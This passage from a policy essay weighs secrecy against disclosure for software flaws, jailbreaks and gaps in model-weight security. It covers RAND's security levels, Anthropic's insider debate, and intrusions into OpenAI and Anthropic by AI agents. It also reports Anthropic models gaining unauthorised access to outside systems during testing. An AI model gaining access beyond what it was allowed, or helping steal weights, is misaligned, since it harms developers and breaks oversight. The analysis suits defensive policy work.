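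None of these studies can fully separate the effect of publication from the circumstances surrounding it. Finders may publish the most serious flaws sooner, and attackers would favour those anyway. Attackers also sometimes hurry to use a flaw before it becomes public. Bilge and Dumitras mention an exploit that attackers sent to 15 organisations in the two weeks before its disclosure, apparently to use it as much as they could.

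### Whether AI has made embargoes pointless

On 28 April 2026, Jeremy Stanley, who works on several open-source projects, started a discussion called *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* on a security mailing list. His projects were receiving a flood of reports from people using large language models to look for flaws. He was tempted to assume that anyone could easily rediscover these flaws, and to stop keeping them under embargo.

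Others agreed, arguing that a model will give similar answers to people who ask it similar questions, so maintainers should treat a flaw found with a model as already public. Clemens Lang had seen several independent groups report the same flaw during an embargo. The Linux kernel developer Greg Kroah-Hartman (Greg KH, 2026) reported receiving duplicates from different groups within the few days it takes to get a fix accepted.

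Bagnall (2026), a developer of Samba, widely used software for sharing files between computers, says that "maybe a third" of its valid security bugs were reported more than once. Herr and colleagues found a rate of 12.7%, but the two figures are only roughly comparable, because Bagnall was giving an impression and included all valid security bugs, while the older study concentrated on serious ones. Bugcrowd's duplicate rates for less serious bugs were already above 25% in 2017. AI has probably raised the rate of duplicates, but these figures don't show by how much.

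Even if a third is right, it does not follow that embargoes are useless. Suppose that by the end of the patch window, a share *p* of flaws has been found by a second party, and that an attacker is as likely to find a flaw as that second party is. With a constant daily chance of discovery, the earlier formula for days removed becomes

share of the patch window that secrecy removes = *p* / −ln(1 − *p*)

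The length of the patch window drops out, so the result depends only on how many flaws a second party finds before the fix.

| Flaws found again before the fix | Source of the rate | Attacker's use that secrecy removes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.87% | Ablon and Bogart, 90 days | Over 99% |
| 12.7% | Herr and colleagues, all four projects | 94% |
| 21.9% | Herr and colleagues, Android | 89% |
| About 33% | Bagnall, Samba | 82% |
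| 90% | Hypothetical | 39% |

If a third of flaws have a second finder before they are fixed, secrecy still prevents most of the use attackers could make of them. Attackers don't find the other two-thirds in time, and they find that third only partway through the period before the fix. An embargo loses most of its value only when nearly every flaw has a second finder before the fix.

The table probably overstates how well embargoes work, because the share of flaws that people report twice is a poor guide to what attackers find. Attackers have no reason to report their discoveries, and some may search harder than the people who do. The calculation also assumes that nobody leaks or steals the report and that all flaws are equally hard to find. In practice, anybody who runs a popular AI tool on the code may find some flaws, while others take an expert months.

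Dahlman (2026) made this distinction in his reply to Stanley, asking whether someone had found the flaw by running a small open model on a desktop computer or whether Anthropic had spent tens of thousands of dollars on computing to find it. Almost anyone can repeat the first search, but few can afford the second. As a rough test, a maintainer could run a cheap model on the affected code. If the model finds the flaw, the maintainer should assume that attackers can too and publish the fix as soon as it is ready. If it doesn't, that is weaker evidence, since a different prompt or model might succeed.

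Stanley also worried that AI companies might train future models on the prompts people used to investigate secret flaws. Dahlman thought this was a minor risk for embargoes on the list, which last at most 14 days, because training a new model takes much longer. He was more concerned that AI tools handle confidential files carelessly.

Dahlman also argued that ending embargoes would do nothing to get flaws fixed. AI has made flaws easier to find and report, but it has helped less with fixing them. If every report became public immediately, maintainers would have to keep dropping their work to deal with apparent emergencies. He wanted them to do that only for real emergencies.

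Bagnall gave another reason to keep coordinating fixes, even if the flaws are hard to hide. Language models make it easier to turn a patch or an announcement into a working attack. In the honeypot study, attackers took 16 days on average to begin attacking a newly patched flaw. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 produced its Firefox attacks before users received the fixes. When several products share a flaw, the first company to publish a fix therefore exposes the other companies' customers, unless they all publish at the same time.

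How much this matters depends on how quickly users install updates. Bagnall works with engineers who seem to plan upgrades of large cloud systems full-time, although their own desktops update automatically. The desktops may be exposed for only hours after a fix appears, but the cloud systems could be exposed for much longer. He doubted that the same security process would suit every project.

### When word got out before the PHP fix

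In October 2026, news of a serious problem in the programming language PHP spread before there was a fix. An estimated 70% of websites use PHP. According to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026), security researchers had used OpenAI and Google models to audit PHP, found two critical flaws, and reported them to the project. The project released emergency fixes on 21 October.

TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) describes how word leaked early and many people feared that attackers using AI would move faster than the fixes. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, which can reduce the danger before a patch exists. The leak therefore helped some defenders as well as any attackers who heard of it. But the restrictions inconvenienced the sites' users, and only organisations that heard the news and had the staff to respond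 could impose them.

By 26 October, five days after the fixes, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable. There were no reports of mass exploitation by then, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). The break-ins show that working attacks existed, but not whether attackers learned what they needed from the leak or from the patch.

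The mild outcome is some evidence that leaking the existence of a flaw need not be disastrous, even in software this common. But five days is a short time, and some quiet break-ins might not yet have been noticed. The urgent response may also have prevented the feared harm. If so, a less famous project with the same leak could fare much worse.

### What carries over to jailbreaks

Ablon and Bogart point out that a low duplicate rate may mean either that the flaws are very hard to find or that there are so many that two searchers seldom pick the same one. Keeping a jailbreak secret works well in the first case but does little in the second, as with Anderson's plentiful bugs.

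AI developers could use duplicates to tell these cases apart. Herr and colleagues suggest that rediscovery could help researchers estimate how many flaws a program contains, much as ecologists estimate animal populations from repeated catches. Suppose two teams test a model separately, each finds 20 universal jailbreaks, and four appear on both lists. The second team has found a fifth of the first team's jailbreaks, so it has probably found about a fifth of all that exist, which would put the total at about 100. If 16 appeared on both lists, the estimate would be 25.

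If the teams' findings overlap a lot, others are likely to find the same jailbreaks, so secrecy would help less, but the developer might be able to fix most of them. The method underestimates the total if both teams use the same techniques, because both will miss the jailbreaks those techniques can't find. Developers could reduce this error by comparing teams that work in different ways.

Attacks on software flaws rise after publication, and this pattern applies to jailbreaks mainly before the developer fixes them. A working prompt is even easier to copy than a software exploit, so publishing one before the fix should lead many more people to use it. The comparison is much weaker after the fix, because a complete fix to a hosted model leaves no unpatched copies to attack. The software record is a better guide to jailbreaks that also work on other companies' models, because each company has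 to fix its own.

Early warnings also help the public less with jailbreaks than with software flaws, because most users of a model can't take a precaution like limiting access to a website. A company that has given a model access to its own systems is an exception, because it can withdraw that access until the developer fixes the problem.

### What carries over to the protection of weights

The record applies most directly to the ordinary software that protects model weights. A company that stores weights uses operating systems and network equipment that many other organisations use. Anyone can look for flaws in these products, and AI tools make the search easier. Because attackers can find the flaws elsewhere, the company can't rely on secrecy and has to install fixes quickly.

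Other weaknesses belong to a single site, such as a badly arranged network or a door that too few guards watch. Such a site doesn't have thousands of outsiders testing it, as Chrome does, and the studies don't measure how often others would find its weaknesses. Rediscovery is probably rare, but an intruder or a dishonest employee could learn of a weakness without searching for it from outside.

The two kinds of weakness can also be more dangerous together. BUSBY's exploits lasted nearly seven years on average, so a well-funded attacker may already know of secret flaws in common products. The attacker may not know which products a particular company uses and where, but could learn this from a confidential security review, even one that contained no new software flaws.

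## Secrecy about weaknesses in the protection of model weights

Few critics of secrecy want companies to publish the weak points of the buildings and networks that hold their model weights. Such details resemble the missile guidance that Schneier would keep classified, and they fit Swire's military category. Secrecy should be more likely to limit attackers here than elsewhere in AI.

### How a weight-security gap differs from a jailbreak

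Far fewer people look for gaps in weight security than for jailbreaks, so a gap that one person finds is less likely to be posted online soon afterwards. Anyone with an account can try a jailbreak on a hosted model, change a few words and try again, but testing a data centre's locks without permission is a crime, and a failed attempt may alert the guards.

The details of a gap in weight security are also of little use to anyone except the company and a thief. Other developers need to hear about a jailbreak because it may work on their models, but a badly placed security camera is a problem only at the site where it's installed. Customers can't fix the camera or use the details to protect themselves. They only need to know whether the company guards its weights well. The company can usually fix the gap without asking thousands of outsiders to install anything.

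In practice the contrast is less sharp, because weights are rarely kept in one place and protected by one company alone. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a RAND report (2024) based partly on interviews with more than 30 experts, considers five settings that need protection: training, research, internal use, public access, and copies that another organisation runs on its own premises. Developers also rent data centres from cloud companies and buy business software from outside suppliers. When a supplier's product has a flaw, the supplier is partly responsible for fixing it.

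### A theft that nobody can reverse

Attackers can no longer use a jailbreak once it is fixed, but a thief who has stolen a model's weights still has them after the developer fixes the security flaw. To run the model, the thief also needs computing power and the model's architecture, which RAND thinks it might be possible to infer from the weights.

By early 2024, the weights of at least one, and arguably two, of the most capable models of their time had leaked irreversibly. RAND cites a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. Both apparently leaked through outsiders to whom the developers had given access, so nobody needed a list of security weaknesses to get the weights.

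A thief needs to succeed only once, as does someone seeking weapons instructions, so the relevant measure is again the chance that an attacker finds the gap before the company fixes it. That chance is 1 − e^(−*W*/*m*), where *W* is the patch window and *m* is the attacker's average search time. Suppose a company needs two years to rebuild part of a data centre to fix a weakness, and an attacker would need ten years on average to discover it. The attacker then has an 18% chance of finding it in time. If someone had published the location, the attacker would only have had to plan the theft, and two years is more than enough time to do that.

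Secrecy looks very valuable in this example, but less so when many groups are searching. If ten equally capable groups search independently, there is an 86% chance that at least one finds the gap within the two years. If the company fixed the gap in 30 days, the chance that at least one group finds it before the fix would be about 8%.

The theft of model weights cannot be undone, which is a reason to fix gaps quickly as well as to hide them. If secrecy lets a company put off an expensive repair, this becomes a reason against secrecy.

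### RAND's five levels

RAND sorts attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the attackers' resources and skill. It defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the class of attack that a system should withstand.

| Level | Attacks it should withstand | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs and completely untargeted attacks | Not specified |
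| SL2 | OC2: professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Not specified |
| SL3 | OC3: crime syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and insiders | 2 |
| SL4 | OC4: most standard operations by leading state hacking groups, which can run over 100 a year | 4 |
| SL5 | OC5: most of the few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities | 8 |

The report lists minimum protective measures for each level, based on 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff and armed break-ins. Experts mostly agreed on the measures for the first two levels. They disagreed much more about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

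Secrecy about the defences appears on these lists only at SL4, which includes designating "sensitive details of the weight security system". By SL3, defenders should assume that attackers have unexpected access or abilities. For example, attackers may work for the company, know of undisclosed software flaws, or have studied the system for longer than its developers did. This is close to Kerckhoffs's assumption that the enemy knows the system. RAND's scheme uses secrecy to supplement defences that should work without it.

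A limit on how much data can leave the servers is a defence of that kind. In one of RAND's examples, each approved researcher can take out 1 gigabyte a month, and at most 50 accounts have this allowance. If the weights took up 1,000 gigabytes, a thief who controlled all 50 accounts would need 20 months to copy them. Designers should leave a wide safety margin, because a compressed or partial copy may also be dangerous. But the limit slows a thief who knows about it as much as one who doesn't, whereas a camera's blind spot becomes a serious weakness once a thief learns where it is.

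### What developers say about the levels they have reached

In 2024 RAND wrote that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that achieving it would probably take help from the national security community. Others have since published a first revision of an *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which sets out requirements for AI data centres. General knowledge of how to protect weights is therefore public, and the dispute is over whether to keep secret how well particular companies apply it.

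The public has little information about how well AI companies protect their model weights. *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights that FAR.AI published, describes the security levels that companies have reached as "not publicly stated anywhere".

Anthropic has at least named the attackers it intends to stop. Under its ASL-3 Security Standard, it promises strong protection against criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques, but not against states that specifically target the company. This is roughly RAND's SL3, except in how it treats insiders. In May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all "sophisticated insiders", which the policy defines as people who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. It had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working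 for a state.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued there that Anthropic was probably breaking this promise. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run data centres that hold Anthropic's weights, and Habryka thought a corporate espionage team at one of these companies could get to the machines if an executive backed it. He considered an attempt unlikely, with about a 6% chance that any of the three would think it worth the risk within a year. But Anthropic's policy covered corporate espionage teams, with no exception for the largest ones.

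Jason Clinton, a security official at Anthropic, replied that the same protections covered its cloud partners, but said he couldn't discuss specific partnerships. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, read "insider" to include people at partner companies, so he said the May amendment had put this threat outside the policy. Habryka estimated that this reading covered 2,000 to 3,000 people, while he and others had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at the partners had authorised access to the weights.

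Habryka accepted that a company can't always offer proof without making itself easier to attack. But much of this argument was about the meaning of "insider". Anthropic could have said who counted as an insider, and roughly how many there were, without describing any of its security measures.

The third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires protection against insider threats. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that the policy also recommends that the industry guard against insiders, including the chief executive, and names SL4. This recommendation is weaker than a promise. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic now thinks some commitments, including one to a RAND security level, make sense only if its rivals match them. Anthropic said in its announcement that some safeguards it had envisaged for more capable models would probably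 be "difficult or impossible" for one company to achieve alone.

This admission was useful because Anthropic let the public know that it wouldn't promise to stop the most capable attackers by itself, without explaining how to carry out an attack.

### How nuclear regulators divide the information

The United States has long kept some information about nuclear plants secret while publishing much of the rest. A 1980 addition to the Atomic Energy Act requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to protect "Safeguards Information", such as guard procedures, alarm layouts and plants' security plans. The Act limits the NRC to the minimum restrictions needed.

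NRC rules also protect the parts of inspection reports that reveal uncorrected security weaknesses. This protection resembles an embargo, because the NRC can consider releasing the information once the operator has corrected the weakness. But it must take into account whether other plants have similar systems.

The NRC treats safety problems, such as a failed pump or an operator's mistake, much more openly. Operators must report significant events, the most urgent of them within hours, and the NRC puts most of these reports on its website. Engineers at other plants can then look for the same fault. Openness is less risky here because these problems aren't caused by an adversary who could learn from the reports.

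In 2004 the NRC went further and stopped publishing the results of its security inspections, which had been part of its public ratings of plants. Watchdog groups such as the Project On Government Oversight argued that such secrecy hid poor security from people living near the plants. They had some reason to worry, because a year earlier Congress's audit office had found that NRC inspectors were treating some security problems as minor, including a guard sleeping on duty for more than half an hour.

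The NRC replied that it had weighed openness against the danger of helping terrorists, and that it would still inspect plants and make operators correct any problems. In 2006 it partly reversed the decision and began publishing cover letters that show whether inspectors found a security problem, but not what the problem was.

The following year, a former security manager warned the NRC that guards were sleeping at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. The NRC passed the complaint to the plant's operator, which didn't substantiate it. The NRC sent its own inspection team only after a television station obtained a guard's video of sleeping colleagues, and the team confirmed the problem.

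The NRC had the warning and could have checked it, so secrecy rules didn't cause this failure. But the case makes it less certain that a regulator with confidential information will act on it. A regulator of AI companies would have less to rely on than the NRC, which has resident inspectors at every operating reactor site and decades of experience.

### Three intrusions at AI developers

In April 2026, a small group of unauthorised users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos model. Tom's Hardware reported that they had asked it only to do simple tasks, such as creating websites, to avoid attracting Anthropic's attention. They could use the model but did not have its weights, so Anthropic could still cut off their access.

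An earlier breach at another company exposed information about Anthropic's systems that helped the group get in. Details that look harmless can be very useful to an intruder, which is a reason to protect them, but Anthropic couldn't keep these details secret by itself.

The security firm Hacktron started looking for flaws at leading AI developers a few months before September 2026. *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI* (Bradbury, 2026) reports that the firm's three researchers used Claude to go from investigating a software flaw to entering an internal OpenAI software repository in under 72 hours. They avoided looking at sensitive information and proved their access by proposing a harmless change. OpenAI fixed its part of the problem about 14 hours after the first report and later paid them $6,500.

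In a similar case, Cathedral, a start-up founded by former members of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency, used AI agents to find a way into Anthropic's business systems through software from outside suppliers. The agents took under 12 hours and reached salary details, job offers, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about advanced models (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*).

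Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems. These held some business contacts and basic user account records, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng (2026). Anthropic said Cathedral had not reached customers' conversations with Claude, source code or model weights. Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. It also switched off the affected software until the suppliers confirmed a fix. The company said it had no evidence that anyone else had used the flaws.

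The companies disagree about what the test proved. Cathedral called the result a wake-up call for American business. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated the implications for national security, broken some of the bug bounty's rules and not disclosed everything it did. Cathedral sells AI security tools, so it benefits from an alarming result, while Anthropic benefits from a mild one. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, read the draft report at the *Washington Post*'s invitation. According to Ifeng's summary, he thought the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

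RAND's list for SL3 supports that criticism, because it includes making any supplier whose staff, code or services could reach sensitive material as secure as the developer. Anthropic's suppliers were evidently less secure than Anthropic, at least for this material.

None of the three intrusions is known to have reached model weights, and none seriously tested the defences around them, since Hacktron stopped at the repository and Anthropic shut Cathedral out. But other information can matter too. A follow-up RAND report covers "algorithmic insights", the techniques and know-how behind AI progress. These are harder to contain than weights because they are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads. A collection of Slack messages about advanced models could well include some.

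### Whether AI agents find gaps too quickly

The case for secrecy depends on a site's weaknesses being hard for outsiders to find. Hacktron and Cathedral found weaknesses in hours or days without a confidential report. Some of the flaws were in ordinary products. Hacktron also found a bug that affected OpenAI and dozens of other major online services, so hiding OpenAI's exposure could not have stopped others from finding the bug elsewhere.

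The 12-hour figure probably understates the effort. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim that Cathedral first spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software. An unnamed US official said that if "a bunch of kids" could do this, China might not be far behind. But Cathedral's founders had raised $160 million and had Anthropic's permission to test. A criminal would have had to worry about arrest and Anthropic's monitoring.

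Search times can also fall suddenly. Hacktron's researchers found a flaw using one Claude model but couldn't turn it into a reliable attack. Bradbury reports that when Anthropic released a newer model, the researchers had a working attack overnight. A company that had left a gap open because nobody could exploit it would have had at most a day's notice.

Government networks may be vulnerable to such searches as well. An official said that Mythos found weaknesses in highly sensitive US systems within hours during a joint exercise with intelligence agencies (Finley, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*). Senator Mark Warner had told a hearing that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems", but the official said the model could not necessarily exploit the weaknesses in that time. The agencies had also arranged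 the test, whereas an outsider would first have to get into networks that the agencies keep isolated from the public.

AI agents have broken into real systems when nobody meant them to. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found that some of its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Chowdhary counts three such incidents.

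Whether faster searching removes the benefit of secrecy depends on how quickly defenders can respond. In the earlier example, an attacker who needed ten years on average had an 18% chance of finding a gap during a two-year repair. If AI makes the search ten times faster, the chance rises to 86%. But if AI also helps the company finish the repair ten times faster, in 73 days, the chance returns to 18%, because it depends only on the ratio of *W* to *m*.

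Defenders can probably keep up with attackers when the gap is in software. OpenAI needed 14 hours to respond, and Anthropic could switch a product off. Defenders also have an advantage in finding gaps because they can give an AI agent the network plans and source code that an outsider lacks, and secrecy helps preserve that advantage.

Buildings and hardware are harder to change than software. RAND expects some of the work for SL5 to take years, including changes to how companies build data centres, and AI can't speed up the construction. But an AI agent on the internet also can't easily inspect a guard rota or a locked room. AI has therefore weakened the case for secrecy most for gaps in internet-connected software. Secrecy is still much more useful for physical gaps and isolated networks, which are hard to search from a distance and slow to repair.

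### Insiders and state services

Employees who work near the weights may already know where the protection is weak, so keeping the details from the public doesn't stop them. The experts RAND consulted generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk. Its SL3 measures would let at most 20 people copy the weights and would require two people to approve changes to sensitive code. Colleagues can also help spot insider threats. In almost 40% of the cases in a US Defense Department study of employees convicted of taking data, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest.

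Too much secrecy inside a company could undermine that last protection, because staff who don't know the rules can't tell when a colleague breaks them. RAND recommends training employees to recognise and report suspicious activity.

State intelligence services can recruit or pressure insiders, buy or discover software flaws in bulk, and wait. RAND notes that once a service has paid to develop tools for such attacks, using them against another target costs little. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. A developer therefore can't conclude that its secrets are safe just because it has seen no intrusion.

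Keeping a report confidential helps somewhat even against the most capable intelligence services, because the report would save them months of reconnaissance and some risk of discovery. But secrecy should make the most difference to attackers in Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone", who could exploit a weak point but not find it themselves. Organised criminals, industrial spies and less capable states probably belong in this group. Amateurs couldn't use the information, and the most capable services have other ways to get it.

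### Hiding the gap or hiding the shortfall

A company can keep secret where its protection of model weights is weak, and it can also keep secret that this protection falls short of the level it has promised. The arguments for secrecy about a particular site mostly concern where the weaknesses are. A thief who learns only that a developer has not reached security level SL3 still doesn't know how to break in.

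RAND similarly accepts that companies have information they can't responsibly share, but says policymakers and others outside the companies need to understand how companies' measures "translate into actual security". A company's own view that its security is good enough isn't sufficient when a failure could harm people who aren't its customers.

Announcing a shortfall carries some risk, because it could help an attacker choosing among five developers identify the one with the weakest defences and concentrate on it. If the announcement halves the attacker's average search time in the earlier example, from ten years to five, the chance of finding the gap during a two-year repair rises from 18% to 33%. If embarrassment also makes the company finish the repair in one year, the chance falls back to 18%. Finishing in less than a year would leave the company safer than if it had said nothing.

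Nobody has measured either effect for AI developers. The nuclear record suggests that publicity can sometimes make an institution act when a private warning has not. A capable thief probably learns little from a published security level, since anyone ready to attempt the theft will study the likely targets anyway.

Regulators can reduce the risk further by giving a company a deadline to fix a shortfall before they publish it. As with an embargo on a jailbreak, the deadline has to be firm, or the slowest companies would have their shortfalls kept secret the longest. In the meantime, regulators could follow the example of the NRC's cover letters and publish whether inspectors found a problem, but not where. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be to publish the security level it claims, which attackers and insiders that claim excludes, and whether an independent assessor agrees.

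The Cathedral case came fairly close to this. The public learned what kinds of systems the agents had reached, how long it took and what Anthropic disputed. As Chowdhary notes, nobody named the suppliers or the specific flaws. Stamos, who had no part in the test but works for another AI company, could comment on the draft report. But the public found out because Cathedral chose to write a report and a newspaper obtained a draft, not because any rule required an independent assessment of Anthropic's security.

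## Whether confidential vulnerability files stay secret

An assessor who inspects a company's defences has to record their weaknesses. Until the company fixes them, that record is worth stealing, and so is any database that collects many such records. Hackers have broken into several such files outside AI, and Microsoft suspected a leak in one other case.

| File | Who got it | Time unnoticed | Known attacks that used it |
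|---|---|---|---|
| Mozilla's restricted bug reports, disclosed 2015 | An unidentified attacker | About a year, perhaps two | One |
| Microsoft's internal bug database, 2013 | A sophisticated hacking group | Not public | None found, but former staff doubt the search |
| NSA hacking tools, leaked 2016–17 | The Shadow Brokers, who published them | Not public | WannaCry, NotPetya |
| CISA's chemical-plant files, 2024 | An unidentified attacker, who may not have reached the files | Up to three days | None |
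| Microsoft's early warnings about SharePoint, 2025 | Possibly a partner company | Leak unproven | Attacks began before the patch, cause unproven |
| F5's files on unfixed flaws, 2025 | A state-backed group linked to China | At least a year | None proven |

### Two stolen bug lists

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, tracks most of its bugs in public but restricts reports about security. An attacker got into the restricted reports with the password of someone who was allowed to read them and who had apparently reused it on another site. Mozilla's *Improving Security for Bugzilla* (2015) gives an unusually exact account of the breach, because the system's logs showed which reports the attacker had opened and when. The attacker opened 185 reports, 53 of which described severe flaws. Mozilla had already fixed 43 of those flaws in the released browser by the time the attacker read about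 them.

The attacker learned of the other ten flaws before Mozilla patched them. Two remained unpatched for less than a week, five for between 7 and 36 days, and three for 131, 157 and 335 days. Mozilla believes the attacker exploited one flaw, which it patched on 6 August 2015. The attack collected private data from Firefox users who visited a Russian news site. Mozilla has no sign that anyone exploited the rest.

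The attacker probably would not have found that flaw without the file. In the study by Herr and colleagues, only 14% of serious Firefox flaws were found independently by someone else before they were fixed. But a capable attacker might have found a different flaw, so the theft may have mainly saved the attacker time rather than made the attack possible.

Microsoft's case is harder to judge. *Microsoft responded quietly after detecting secret database hack in 2013* (Menn, 2017) relied on five former employees, who said hackers had broken into a database describing critical, unfixed flaws in Windows and other products. According to Silicon UK's *Microsoft 'Did Not Disclose 2013 Breach Of Bug Database'*, Microsoft acknowledged in February 2013 an intrusion affecting "a small number of computers", but never told customers about the database.

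The former employees thought Microsoft had fixed the flaws within months. The company compared the stolen information with breaches at other organisations around that time and found no evidence that anyone had used it. Three of the five told Menn that the comparison had too little data to be conclusive. Spies who used the flaws against a few chosen targets could easily have escaped notice.

### How much of WannaCry came from the leak

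The file that did the most damage contained working tools, which are much easier to use than descriptions of flaws. From the summer of 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools taken from the US National Security Agency (NSA). CERT-EU, the security team for EU institutions, dates one large release to 14 April 2017. Four weeks later, the WannaCry ransomware, which locks a computer's files and demands payment, spread using one of the leaked exploits. CCDCOE's *WannaCry (2017)* reports that it affected more than 300,000 computers in 150 countries. WannaCry and NotPetya, another attack that used the tools, each cost billions of dollars, according to Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019).

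An earlier version of WannaCry gives a rough idea of what would have happened without the leak. Symantec found it almost identical to the May version, except that it spread with stolen passwords instead of the NSA exploit. It appeared in only a small number of attacks between February and April. IBTimes UK's *Symantec cyber sleuths* reports that the first known infection spread to more than 100 computers within two minutes, and that at least five more organisations had been hit by late March. The leaked exploit therefore seems to explain most of the difference in scale between these attacks and the hundreds of thousands of infections in May, unless the attackers were holding back while they tested the program.

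But the exploit worked only on computers without the latest updates. Microsoft had released a fix on 14 March, a month before the April leak, according to its *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* (2017). The head of the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, said in a statement accompanying its *Investigation* that the National Health Service could have prevented the attack by following basic security practice. Harm on that scale required both the leak and the missing updates, so it makes little sense to assign each a percentage of the harm.

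The NSA had probably lost sole control of some tools even earlier. Symantec's *Buckeye* reports that a hacking group used versions of them at least a year before the leak. Those versions differed from the published ones, so the group may have obtained them some other way. Securing the NSA's own copies might not have stopped that group, but it would have kept the tools from the people behind WannaCry for longer.

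After a complete fix, a stolen jailbreak for a hosted model could cause lingering harm of this kind only on other companies' models.

### A government file on vulnerable sites

The nearest precedent for a register of weight-security gaps is a system run by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Chemical plants had used it to send the government their vulnerability assessments, security plans and lists of the dangerous chemicals they held. On 23 January 2024, an attacker got into a network device connected to the system. CISA noticed the intrusion on 26 January and took the system offline (CISA, 2024).

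CISA's investigators found no sign that the attacker had gone beyond that device or taken any data. The agency had encrypted the files and kept the keys where the attacker couldn't reach them. In a letter dated almost five months after the intrusion, it still warned the plants that someone could have seen their information. The submissions at risk went back to June 2007.

If the attacker had read the files, the plants could not have responded as quickly as Mozilla did. A browser maker can issue an update within days, but a plant may have to rebuild a fence or move a storage tank. A data centre that holds model weights may also need slow physical changes.

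### Leaks through trusted partners

An authorised reader can leak a confidential file without anyone hacking into it. Microsoft runs an early-warning programme that tells security companies about flaws before it patches them, so that they can prepare protection for their customers. Microsoft told members about flaws in SharePoint, its document-sharing software, on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July 2025. It saw the first attempts to exploit them on 7 July, as Satter reported in *Microsoft scales back Chinese access to cyber early warning system*. Some experts thought a member had probably misused the information. China denied involvement in the attacks.

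Microsoft released a patch on 8 July, according to ProPublica. Attackers could have studied it to develop the later attacks, but not the attempts made the day before its release. A leak or independent discovery could explain those. Lawfare describes a similar sequence in 2021, when hackers exploited flaws in Microsoft's email server software after the company had shared some details with its partners and shortly before it released the patch. The similar timing makes a leak more plausible but doesn't prove one.

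Microsoft investigated, but declined to tell Reuters how far the inquiry had got. *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (Bloomberg, 2025) reports that Microsoft limited access to the programme for companies in countries that require them to report flaws to their governments. *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China* (Paganini, 2025) reports that those companies now get general written descriptions instead of code demonstrating the flaw.

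### A theft whose effects are still unclear

F5 makes equipment that directs and protects traffic on large organisations' networks. It discovered on 9 August 2025 that hackers had stolen source code and details of flaws it was still working on, according to Bloomberg's *US Warns of 'Catastrophic' Hacks After Cyber Firm F5 Breach* (2025). F5 announced the theft 67 days later and released patches the same day. In *Lessons we are learning from our security incident* (2025), it said that its "controls were uneven" and that it knew of no attacks using the stolen information.

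In March 2026, F5 learned that attackers were exploiting one of the flaws it had published on the day of the announcement. F5 had thought the flaw could only disrupt its equipment, but raised the severity score to 9.8 out of 10 because attackers could use it to run their own code. Help Net Security's *Attackers are exploiting RCE vulnerability in BIG-IP APM systems (CVE-2025-53521)* (2026) notes that nobody has said when the exploitation began. The stolen file is a likely source if it began before October 2025, but if it began later, the attackers could have worked from the public patch.

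### What these cases can't tell us

News reports cover stolen vulnerability files, not those that stayed secret, so the known cases illustrate what can happen after a theft but don't reliably show how often thefts happen. Thousands of companies keep lists of unfixed bugs, and when Menn wrote in 2017, Microsoft's was only the second such corporate database known to have been breached. Thefts may be rare, or victims may seldom notice or admit to them. Microsoft's breach, for example, became public only because former employees talked to a reporter more than four years later.

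The known cases probably also give a distorted picture of the harm, because ransomware victims always find out they were attacked, while spies try to avoid detection. A file that appears to have led to no attacks may have led to several that nobody noticed.

There is no clear public example from 2026 of anyone stealing an AI developer's file of jailbreaks or weight-security gaps. The closest case is Cathedral's intrusion into Anthropic's business systems, which Abdullahi (2026) covered in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*. Cathedral reached internal messages, where staff often discuss security problems, but nothing published suggests that it found a list of such problems. The unauthorised users who reached Anthropic's Mythos model in April benefited from information exposed in another company's breach, though public accounts don't describe that information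 as a vulnerability file.

AI tools have also created a new way for such a file to leak. Between July and November 2026, the security company Dragos sent widely used AI services about two million prompts, each containing a unique web address and login details that would alert Dragos if anyone used them. BagheeraAltered (2026) reports in the newsletter article *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* that third parties used some of these details, but doesn't say how often. Dragos attributed the leaks to breaches at AI providers, unauthorised access by companies that resell AI services, and careless handling of data. An official who pastes a confidential jailbreak report into one of these services for a summary could expose it without anyone breaking into the regulator's systems.

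### Ways to limit the damage

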